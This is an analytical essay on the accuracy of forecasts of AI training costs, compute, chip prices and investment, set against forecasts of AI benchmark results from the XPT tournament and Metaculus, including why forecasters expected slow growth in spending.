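Total corporate investment in AI fell by 30% in 2022 and by another 21% in 2023, while the cost of the largest training runs was rising on a trend of about 2.4 times a year. Someone who predicted training costs from investment in AI companies would have got the direction wrong.

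Most of the fall came from mergers and acquisitions, which dropped by $93 billion between 2021 and 2023, or 58% of the total decline. These deals don't pay for computing, because the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders. Private investment, which does give AI companies money to spend, accounted for only 26% of the decline.

The largest training runs are also tiny compared with total corporate investment. Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $192 million at rental prices, about 0.1% of the 2023 total. If Google had spent three times as much, the extra money would have equalled about 0.2% of the total. The series doesn't include Google's spending on the run, because Google is part of a publicly traded company and paid for the run itself.

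Investment depends heavily on conditions outside AI. Our World in Data notes that interest rates and investor sentiment can change the figures, and that one large deal can cause a spike. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made investors less willing to fund young companies across the economy. A developer that had already raised money, or had a profitable parent company, could keep increasing its spending on training.

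Investment can also be recorded in a different year from the spending it funds. Suppose a company raises $1 billion in 2021 and spends $100 million of it on training that year, $300 million in 2022 and $600 million in 2023. The investment series records $1 billion in 2021 and nothing in the next two years, while the company's training spending rises sixfold.

Capital spending doesn't follow training costs closely either. The four large companies together spent about $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after expanding rapidly, which offset increases elsewhere. Total spending can therefore stay flat while more of it goes to AI, and when it rises, it can still include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

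This difference between broad and narrow measures helps explain why the investment forecasts had smaller errors. Total investment, which covers thousands of deals, can't keep growing as fast as spending by the few companies at the frontier. From 2021 to 2025, total corporate investment rose by about 60% before inflation, while the training compute of the largest known run rose several hundredfold. A forecaster who expected moderate growth could therefore be close on investment and far off on compute.

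### Capital spending up to 2026

The four companies' capital spending rose by roughly 50% in 2024 and more than 60% in 2025. Both Metaculus groups had expected investment to grow by only about a third a year, although the Pros' median for 2025 was still close to the actual level.

The 2025 figure depends somewhat on what is counted. The $375 billion total covers cash payments for property and equipment. Microsoft and Meta also obtain equipment through finance leases, long-term agreements that work much like buying on credit. Including these raises the total to about $410 billion, or about $345 billion in 2021 dollars, which is very close to the Pros' forecast of $340 billion.

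Stanford HAI says Google reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, but Alphabet's own results show about $91 billion. Using $150 billion would raise the four-company cash total to about $435 billion, or $365 billion in 2021 dollars, and the Pros' forecast would be 7% too low rather than 8% too high. Alphabet's results are the better source, but the forecast is fairly close with either figure.

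In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. The midpoints total about $505 billion, compared with about $375 billion in 2025 for these three companies and Microsoft combined. If the question had meant capital spending, the Pros' forecast for 2025 would have looked accurate at the end of that year. But the three companies' plans for 2026 come to roughly $410 billion in 2021 dollars, 20% above that forecast even without Microsoft.

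## Were inputs forecast better or worse than benchmark results?

Superforecasters did worse on training cost than on benchmark results (AI systems' scores on standard tests and in competitions). They underestimated both, but the cost of the largest training run was probably above their 90% interval, while three of the four benchmark results were probably inside their intervals. The experts probably did worse on cost too, though there is less evidence for them. Total investment in AI companies is the only input that anyone forecast clearly better than benchmark results, and only the Metaculus forecasters predicted it.

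### Why dollars and test scores need a common scale

Spending on training has no upper limit and tends to grow by a percentage each year, so it makes sense to describe a forecast's error as a factor. A test score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 57% can be too low by a factor of at most about 1.75, however badly the forecaster misjudged AI.

An earlier contest shows how much the choice of scale matters. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict, a year ahead, scores on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The table uses the forecasts and results that Ajeya Cotra reports for June 2022.

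| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 13% | 57% |
| Result | 50% | 68% |
| Error in percentage points | 37 | 11 |
| Result ÷ forecast | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Wrong answers, forecast ÷ result | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The MATH error is more than three times the MMLU error when measured in percentage points or as a ratio of scores, but the two are similar when measured as a ratio of wrong answers. None of these numbers is directly comparable with a cost forecast that was too low by a factor of 11.

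Three measures avoid the problem because they don't depend on a question's units: the probability forecasters gave to what happened, whether the outcome fell inside their 90% interval, and how many years before the forecast date it arrived.

### The probability given to what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that XPT participants gave to four AI results. One is a result on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages of text. Another concerns when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high-school students.

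| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, these figures are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have a tiny probability. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because outcomes would fall above and below its medians equally often. Both groups' figures were far below 50%.

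The superforecasters' 95th percentile for training cost was $70 million. The largest run by the end of 2024 probably cost several times as much, so a typical superforecaster gave a cost that high less than a 5% chance. That is lower than the probability they gave any of the three test scores, but it could be higher or lower than the 2.3% they gave the Olympiad result.

It is tempting to replace "less than 5%" with an exact figure. One way is to assume that the upper half of the forecast follows a lognormal curve through the median of $35 million and the 95th percentile of $70 million. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so:

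standard deviation = ln(70 ÷ 35) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.42

distance to $178 million = ln(178 ÷ 35) ÷ 0.42 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations

The curve gives about a 1 in 18,000 chance of a cost of at least $178 million, the figure at which Metaculus resolved one year of its question on the most expensive training run. For GPT-4.5's estimated $390 million, the chance is about 1 in 190 million, which is implausibly low as a superforecaster's real opinion.

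The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. For example, a power law, which has a much fatter tail, can pass through the same two points. Alternatively, the lognormal curve could be as wide above the median as the superforecasters' forecast was below it. They allowed for a cost 3.5 times lower than their median but only twice as high, so equal width would have put their 95th percentile at about $120 million.

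| Assumed upper tail | $178 million or more | $390 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, through $35 million and $70 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 190 million |
| Power law, through the same points | 1 in 440 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Lognormal, as wide above the median as below | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |

Another problem with fitting any curve is that the $35 million and $70 million are medians of different people's answers, so they don't belong to one person's distribution. Suppose 28 of 31 superforecasters gave $178 million almost no chance and three gave it 20%. The group's average probability would be about 2%, but the three would barely affect the medians. So the data don't support an estimate more precise than "less than 5% from a typical participant".

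Other forecasters have been much less certain about the same quantity. For the year that resolved at $178 million, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a contest run with writers at Vox, shows a median forecast of $128 million. The middle half of the forecast ran from $60 million to $214 million, which includes the result. Those forecasters may have had much more recent information, which would explain their higher median. But more information should also have made them more certain, and the middle half of their forecast alone covers a factor of 3.5, compared with 7 for the superforecasters' whole 90% interval.

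On the most lenient reading of the cost question, the superforecasters did no worse than on the benchmarks. If only announced training runs count, at amortised cost, the highest cost was about $50 million. Under the first lognormal curve, the chance of a cost at least that high was about 20%, the same as for QuALITY. The curve is more reliable here because $50 million lies between the two percentiles it passes through.

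The experts probably gave the training cost outcome of $178 million a lower probability than the 24.6% that domain experts gave the benchmark results on average. This is a rough inference from the experts' median of $60 million. On a lognormal curve with that median, a 24.6% chance of a cost of at least $178 million requires a 95th percentile of about $800 million, or 13 times the median. The experts would have had to be extremely uncertain to forecast that, whereas the superforecasters' 95th percentile was twice their median. The comparison is also inexact because the benchmark figures come from AI specialists alone, while the cost median includes other experts.

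### Whether the outcome was inside the interval

A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. If the probabilities for the benchmarks mean what they appear to, any result to which a group gave more than a 5% chance was inside its interval. By this test, all four results fell inside the domain experts' intervals and three fell inside the superforecasters'. The exception was the Olympiad gold medal, which came before the superforecasters' interval began.

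The MMLU result is the least certain of the superforecasters' three successes. Their average probability of 7.2% could come from a few people who thought the score quite likely and many who gave it less than 5%. If so, an interval made from median forecasts would not have included the score.

The superforecasters' two input forecasts that can be checked directly did worse than their benchmark forecasts. Hadshar found that the price of computing was already outside their interval in 2023. Training cost was almost certainly above their interval if GPT-4.5 counts, and inside it only on the lenient reading. Gemini Ultra's training compute falls within the derived interval, but GPT-4.5's does not.

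This measure counts a near miss the same as a large one. A cost of $75 million would have fallen outside the interval, just as $390 million did. The measure also favors wide intervals, since one from $1 million to $10 billion would have contained every estimate of the cost. The domain experts' four out of four on the benchmarks may partly reflect wider intervals. They also gave each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but a wider interval around an equally low median could produce that difference too.

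### How many years early the outcome arrived

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose estimated training cost of $490 million was above the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050. The same month, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median year for a gold medal was about 2035, and the domain experts' was about 2030. The superforecasters' forecasts were therefore about 10 years too late on the Olympiad and at least 25 years too late on spending.

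The comparison looks different with the 2030 cost medians, which were $100 million for superforecasters and $180 million for experts. OpenAI had probably spent more than both amounts on one training run by September 2024, about six years early, on either measure of cost. Spending could have passed a 2030 forecast made in late 2022 at most about eight years early, so the six-year gap understates how far off the expected path was.

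Forecasts for two or more dates also make it possible to work out when forecasters would have expected any given value. The superforecasters thought the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years from a 2024 level of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By July 2023, a dollar already bought at least 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. On the superforecasters' path, that would have taken until late 2029:

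4.1 years × log2(1.6 × 10^18 ÷ 7 × 10^17) ≈ 4.9 years after the end of 2024

The other rows in the table use the same method where no forecast gives the date directly.

| What happened | Forecasters | Expected | Arrived | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million training run | Superforecasters | end of 2050 | by July 2025 | 25 |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters | about 2035 | July 2025 | 10 |
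| 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar | Superforecasters | late 2029 | by July 2023 | at least 6 |
| $180 million training run | Experts | end of 2030 | by September 2024 | at least 6 |
| Olympiad gold | Domain experts | about 2030 | July 2025 | 5 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run | Metaculus Pros | autumn 2029 | July 2025 | 4 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run | Metaculus public | mid-2028 | July 2025 | 3 |
| $490 billion of AI investment | Metaculus Pros | 2027 | 2025 | 2 |

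Measuring errors in years makes them look larger for forecasters who expect slow growth. Between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles about every 13 years, so an error of a factor of two becomes an error of 13 years. The Metaculus Pros expected training compute to double every 11 months, so the same error amounts to less than a year. Their compute forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 17, but their forecast path reaches the actual 2025 level only four years late, mainly because they expected fast growth.

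Luck also affected the date of the gold medal. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A second very hard problem could have delayed the medal until 2026. The superforecasters' date would then have been nine years too late instead of ten, and the ranking would be the same.

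### A verdict for each input

Training cost is the input that the superforecasters most clearly forecast worse than the benchmark results. Their forecasts were worse than on all four benchmarks when measured by the interval or the number of years, and worse than on three of the four when measured by probability. Counting only announced runs and amortised cost would change the assessment of the 2024 forecast, but Grok 4's amortised cost still exceeded the median forecast for 2050.

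The experts probably forecast training cost slightly worse than benchmark results. Cost reached their median forecast for 2030 at least six years early, and the Olympiad result came about five years earlier than they expected. Both dates are uncertain and there were few experts, so this difference means little by itself. The probability calculation is stronger evidence that they forecast cost worse, because their cost forecast would have needed an enormous spread to match their benchmark forecasts.

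The direct forecasts of training compute come from Metaculus, so they are compared here with benchmark forecasts from Metaculus. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored several groups' forecasts of MATH and MMLU for June 2023 and found those on Metaculus well calibrated. In Metaculus' other tournament, forecasts of 2023 training compute were too low by a factor of 3.8 among the public and 7.7 among Pro forecasters. Metaculus forecasters thus seem to have done worse on compute than on test scores over about the same period, although the two groups may not have included the same people.

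| Input | Forecasters | Compared with benchmarks | Where the measures disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Superforecasters | worse | probability can't separate it from Olympiad gold |
| Training cost | Experts | probably worse | the difference in years is small |
| Price of computing | Superforecasters | no clear order | outside the interval, but fewer years early than Olympiad gold |
| Training efficiency | Superforecasters and experts | no verdict | no official outcome |
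| Training compute | Metaculus, both groups | probably worse | a large factor, but only three or four years |
| AI investment | Metaculus, both groups | better | the public was closer in 2025, the Pros in 2023 |

The verdict on investment is about the size of the errors. The Pros missed the 2025 total by a factor of only 1.4, but this may reflect the question more than their skill, because a broad investment total is unlikely to grow as fast as spending at the frontier.

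### Whether so few questions can support a ranking

This comparison may amount to two or three independent observations, because it uses four benchmark results and a handful of inputs, many of which are correlated. The same language models set the records on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so one unexpectedly good model would produce three surprises. Training cost and training compute also overlap, because the cost includes paying for the compute.

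The superforecasters were too cautious on all four benchmarks, on training cost and on the price of computing. How strongly this suggests a common underestimate depends on how independent the six questions were, because forecasts on correlated questions tend to err in the same direction. If the questions were independent and each outcome was equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of all six showing faster progress than forecast would be 1 in 64, which is fairly strong evidence. If they amount to two independent observations, one about benchmarks and one about inputs, the chance is 1 in 4.

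The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found that machines capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high, an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude. This is larger than any estimate of their error on training cost, so training cost was not the tournament's worst forecast.

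Errors in the same direction also don't show which kind of question people forecast worse. For superforecasters, the ranking depends on the sizes of the errors, and among the inputs it depends heavily on training cost. The price forecast is weaker evidence than it seems, because many participants used the same outdated Wikipedia article. The ranking is less fragile with respect to the benchmarks. Leaving out the Olympiad would strengthen it, since superforecasters gave each of the other three results a probability of more than 5%.

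Evidence from other forecasting exercises is mixed. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated compute and indicators such as the number of research papers, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research. The author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Still, they are a counterexample to the claim that forecasters always underestimate compute, or always underestimate it by more than benchmark progress.

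A later survey suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI and expected very capable systems soon. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 included scores on five benchmarks and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Revenue helps pay for computing, though it is not strictly an input.

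| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
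| Revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, while three of the five benchmark forecasts were within about 10% of the result. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, as with the XPT's cost forecast. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Tripling that total would still have given only $19 billion.

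The XPT's domain experts gave the four AI results 2.5 times as much probability as its superforecasters did. This gap also calls for caution, because superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Neither group, judged by its individual members, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Did low spending forecasts cause low score forecasts?

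The superforecasters may have underestimated benchmark scores because they underestimated spending, since someone who expects small training runs should also expect weaker models. This would fully explain the benchmark errors only if the higher-than-expected scores came from larger runs and not from better methods.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Researchers often combine them as effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. In the 26 months between the end of XPT forecasting and the end of 2024, the superforecasters' efficiency forecast (compute needs halving every 19 months) implies a 2.6-fold gain. Epoch AI's estimate for language models, a halving every eight months, implies a 9.5-fold gain. On that estimate, the superforecasters underestimated methods by a factor of 3.7, or 0.57 orders of magnitude. Their shortfall in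 compute depends on which training run counts:

| Largest run counted | Shortfall from scale | Shortfall from methods | Share due to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 2.0 times (0.31) | 3.7 times (0.57) | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 | 11 times (1.03) | 3.7 times (0.57) | 64% |

Underestimated scale therefore accounts for between a third and two thirds of the shortfall, and nearly all of the error in scale came from spending. Scale's share is uncertain because the superforecasters were asked about image recognition and the eight-month rate for language models is disputed. If better methods had advanced at the superforecasters' rate, underestimated scale would account for the whole shortfall.

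This calculation also leaves out methods that let models do new things rather than do old things more efficiently. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That training also takes compute, so methods and scale are not fully separate, but a forecaster who knew only the cost of the largest training run would have had little reason to expect the jump.

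The four XPT benchmarks probably depended on scale to different degrees. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, close to the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for experts in each subject. It was trained with about eight times as much compute as Minerva, the largest model XPT participants knew about, so scale plausibly explains much of the surprise on MMLU.

The creators of the MATH test gave forecasters a reason not to link scores to spending. According to Cotra, they found in 2021 that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who believed them could have predicted training costs perfectly and still forecast too low a score on MATH. Minerva then raised the published record from about 7% to 50%, one day before the deadline in Steinhardt's contest. It was a large model, but Google had also trained it specially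 on mathematical text.

Methods seem to have contributed even more to the Olympiad result. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company's model was not built for the Olympiad and used new general-purpose techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Olympiad proofs are hard to check because they run to several pages. This evidence is only suggestive, because Brown had an interest in presenting the techniques as important and OpenAI didn't disclose how much compute the model used.

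XPT participants also disagreed about whether scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, would continue to hold. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists arguments from different teams on both sides. Participants who trusted these laws should have forecast higher benchmark scores if they forecast higher spending, but those who expected the laws to break down would not necessarily have done so.

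The 2025 survey shows that people can also forecast benchmark scores well while getting financial figures wrong. Steinhardt's record supports a weaker version of this point. In mid-2022, around the time XPT participants were making their first forecasts, he predicted MATH and MMLU scores for the following summer. The results fell close to the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. His MATH forecast a year earlier had been well below the result, so seeing the jump in 2022 may have been enough to correct his score forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tracking different types of forecasters on questions six to 24 months ahead, partly because of results like these.

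The XPT's experts gave higher forecasts than its superforecasters for both spending and benchmark scores. A causal link between the two would produce this pattern, but so would general optimism about AI, so comparing the groups doesn't show whether there was such a link.

A better test would use individual answers to see whether the participants who forecast the lowest spending also forecast the lowest benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute has published an analysis that divides participants into four groups by accuracy. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, but it didn't compare spending forecasts with score forecasts.

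Even with the individual answers, the test would be weak. Only about 32 of roughly 80 to 90 superforecasters answered the cost question. If a similar number answered the MATH question, and the organisers' random assignment determined who answered each, about 12 people would have answered both. With 12 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate link between the two errors.

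## Why the forecasters expected slow growth in spending

Many XPT forecasters believed the largest recent training runs had cost around $10 million, and they expected only a modest rise. Their reasons were plausible in the autumn of 2022, when technology companies were cutting costs and training compute was, by the best-known estimate, growing too fast to last. But most of these reasons concerned technology spending in general or the distant future, and had little bearing on what one rich company might spend on one training run by 2024.

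Each team summarised its discussion in a rationale, and these rationales are the evidence for the forecasters' reasoning. Hadshar quotes eight teams on the spending question. The rationales list the arguments each team considered, but they don't show how much each argument changed the forecasts.

### Two ways to reach a number

One team said its forecasts were split between two methods. The lower forecasts, including the team's median, came from multiplying the cost of current projects by a modest factor. The superforecasters' median for 2024, 3.5 times the supposed current cost of $10 million, fits this method.

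The higher forecasts followed Ajeya Cotra, who had worked backwards from what a company could eventually afford:

1. The largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion each, about ten times their cash in hand.
2. A company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project, which would give it $100–500 billion.
3. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for the final training run, so a company might spend about $100 billion on that run by 2040.
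4. Getting from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 requires spending to double roughly every two years.

Cotra assumed that a single training run could cost at most 1% of the largest country's GDP, or about $300 billion today. She based this limit on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

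This method is better at estimating how much a company could spend on a training run than at predicting when it would choose to spend that much. In 2020, Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. XPT participants knew of no run close to $80 million, so they had some reason to distrust forecasts made this way. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at a rental cost of about $79 million. Cotra's second date was only about eight months too early, though people outside OpenAI could not have known that at the time.

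### The arguments for low spending

**Costs had been stable near $10 million.** One team wrote that AlphaZero, a game-playing system that Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, and PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, had cost similar amounts to train. If so, the record had hardly risen in more than four years. But typical costs can rise quickly while the record stays flat, if the old record was exceptional for its time. On the trend that Cottier and colleagues later measured, the cost of a typical frontier model rose more than 40-fold between those two announcements. By 2022, typical frontier models had caught up with the old record, so further growth would break it.

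The costs of the team's two examples were also hard to estimate, because Google trained both models on its own TPU chips. In Cottier and colleagues' study, the trend explains 58% of the variation in cost among all 41 models, but 77% when models trained on TPUs are excluded. Because costs vary so much around the trend, two models are a poor basis for judging whether costs have stopped growing.

**The trend could not continue.** In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. One XPT team calculated that the largest experiment in 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend. According to an AI Impacts note the team also cited, the trend would bring costs to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

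The team was right to reject that trend. But many forecasters replaced it with very slow growth, when they could have chosen something in between. A slower trend for compute had already appeared in print by 2022. For cost, Epoch AI now estimates growth of 3.5 times a year since 2020, compared with 2.4 times in Cottier and colleagues' longer series. Starting from $10 million in October 2022, those rates give:

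| Growth per year | Cost at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (implied by the superforecasters' median) | $35 million |
| 2.4 times | about $67 million |
| 3.5 times | about $150 million |
| 10 times (OpenAI's 2018 trend for compute) | about $1.5 billion |

Alphabet and Microsoft could also easily have afforded a $100 million training run by 2024. Each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, so the run would have used less than 0.1% of either company's reserves.

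**Companies were cutting costs.** One team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over and that Meta and Google were cutting back. This was a fair description of the industry, and the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta was flat from 2022 to 2023. But Google and Meta went on to train Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, which at rental prices were the two most expensive runs announced before the deadline. Gemini Ultra's $192 million was about 0.1% of the four companies' capital spending in 2023, so Google could economise elsewhere and still pay for it. Companies that relied on outside investors kept spending too. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

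**Cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset larger models.** One team expected this to produce a plateau after 2030, or even a fall in costs. The effect of cheaper chips is easy to calculate. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years, which is about 1.5 times a year:

growth in cost ≈ 5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.3 times a year

This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5. Chips would have had to become five times cheaper every year to keep costs level. The superforecasters expected prices to fall much more slowly, by only enough to offset compute growth of 18% a year.

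Better algorithms could save more, but only for a developer trying just to match an existing model. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, matching last year's best language model takes about a third as much compute. The leading developers used those savings to train better models and also increased their spending. The question covered only the largest experiment, so cheaper models that matched older ones did not affect the answer.

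**Scarce data would keep language models small.** In research published in March 2022, DeepMind found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The research introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One XPT team inferred from it that there wouldn't be enough data to train models of more than about 100 billion parameters well, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

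At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens. Training it would take:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This training run would cost less than $5 million at the price OpenAI paid for GPT-4's compute, by the rental estimate. Spending on language models would have fallen if data had been that scarce, but Meta found 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, almost eight times as many, and used about 32 times as much compute. DeepMind's result was a reason to train a smaller model on more text for any given budget, but not to cut the budget unless the text ran out. Another team doubted the argument about scarce data at the time because developers could also use other data, such as video.

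One team thought it unwise to run training for more than a few months, and suggested that this might limit the cost of a single experiment. The premise has held up fairly well, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 for three to five and a half months. But cost also depends on the number of chips. At $2.12 per chip per hour, $35 million rents about 5,600 H100s for four months, while OpenAI used roughly 63,000. The team recognised that its argument depended on how many chips could work in parallel, and that limit turned out to be much higher than the forecasts required.

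Limits on the length of training runs may matter more later. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks this source of growth could end around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, which would keep costs rising.

Teams also suggested that companies had been spending to show off, or that future AI systems would consist of many small models trained separately. The second idea could still be right for 2050. One team doubted that the concept of a "single AI experiment" would make sense by then, because developers might improve long-lived models bit by bit.

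### The arguments for high spending

The participants who expected more spending gave reasons that have held up better. One team wrote that developers would spend more as AI created more value. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion, roughly 60 times the cost of training Grok 4. But revenue can't explain the first large training runs, because OpenAI paid for GPT-4 before it had a popular product.

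Competition explains those better. One team of forecasters pointed to rivals with "deep pockets and strong incentives" to develop and sell AI. Within about two and a half years of GPT-4's training, Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI had all completed larger runs. Each company had a reason to spend more than its rivals, even if the companies would collectively have preferred to spend less.

Other participants imagined a public project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider, or a contest between the United States and China. Private companies have so far paid for all the largest known training runs, so spending passed the forecasts without any such project. One participant gave an astronomical figure for the distant future, reasoning that AI could cause explosive economic growth. A single forecast has almost no effect on a group median, however large it is.

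These arguments had little influence on the typical forecast. In the team that made the point about commercial value, the median for 2024 was only $25 million.

### What forecasters could have known about GPT-4

The superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for 2024 may have been too low when they made it. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. Hadshar noted that, on this estimate, the forecast was already substantially too small in October 2022. The later amortised estimate of $40 million makes this less certain. Given the error range that Cottier and colleagues published, there is roughly a 60% chance that the true amortised cost was above $35 million. The rental estimate is much stronger evidence that the forecast was too low.

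Participants could not have known any of these figures, but they could have allowed for their ignorance, because the question covered unreleased experiments. Cotra's 2020 report contained a rough way to do this, a guess that the most expensive unreleased run was 2 to 8 times as large as a leading published one. Using a factor of 4 and leaving the superforecasters' growth unchanged gives:

$10 million × 4 × 3.5 = $140 million

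That is still well below the $390 million estimate for GPT-4.5, but four times the actual forecast. The forecasters could have made this correction without inside information about OpenAI.

Hadshar found no sign that participants had considered unreleased runs, but the tournament's report mentions them among the arguments for lower forecasts. In a comment under Ajeya Cotra's post, Lukas Finnveden quoted the passage, which notes that the most expensive experiments might not be public, and pointed out that this was irrelevant to the question. At least some participants therefore seem to have noticed that runs might be secret and adjusted their forecasts in the wrong direction, perhaps because they expected the answer to be based on published runs.

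### How forecasts moved during discussion

The experts' forecasts fell during discussion, while the superforecasters' rose slightly. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, reported in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the forecast of the domain experts, who were AI specialists, dropped from $10 billion to $180 million, a factor of 56. He doesn't give the year the forecast was for, but it was almost certainly 2030, since his other group figures in the same passage are for that year. He added that forecasts converged more on this question than on most others about AI.

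The first forecast now looks better than the second. Grok 4 had cost $490 million by July 2025, and spending would need to grow by only about 74% a year from then to reach $10 billion by the end of 2030. The first forecast will be closer, measured in orders of magnitude, if any run costs more than about $1.3 billion by then.

However, the median can fall without anyone changing their mind. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, and only five to seven AI specialists answered each input question. Suppose that five specialists forecast $100 million, $180 million, $10 billion, $20 billion and $50 billion. Their median is $10 billion. If the two with the highest forecasts leave, the median falls to $180 million. Separating the effects of persuasion and dropout would require individual forecasts from before and after the discussion, and few people gave both.

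McCluskey's own median forecasts were $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030. The 2024 forecast was within a factor of 1.3 of GPT-4.5's estimated rental cost, but it was six times too high if the comparison includes only announced runs and uses amortised cost. One good forecast among more than 30 could be luck, but it shows that a participant could reach a high figure with public information and keep to it through months of debate.

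### Groupthink and other explanations

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, commented under Cotra's post that the spending forecasts were evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. In his experience, they deferred to each other a great deal. He thought the habit made sense, because superforecasters usually forecast well and people in tournaments learn to trust them.

Superforecasters made up 60–70% of the people who answered the spending question, and McCluskey suspected that their greater numbers put mild peer pressure on the domain experts. The experts' median also moved much further than the superforecasters', as it would if the smaller group had deferred to the larger one.

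McCluskey also thought that part of the scoring gave participants "an incentive for groupthink", because it rewarded forecasts that matched other people's medians. But that part applied to the long-run questions. Bonuses for 2024 and 2030 forecasts depended on the outcome, so a participant who expected a $300 million training run had a financial reason to forecast one.

Several teams' written rationales recorded a split between low and high forecasts and explained both sides, which suggests that the groups didn't suppress disagreement. McCluskey also complained that participants often couldn't see each other's forecasts because people had entered them in the wrong order, which would have made copying harder. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking medians improved accuracy. That improvement would be unlikely if most participants had copied each other, although it doesn't rule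 out copying on this question.

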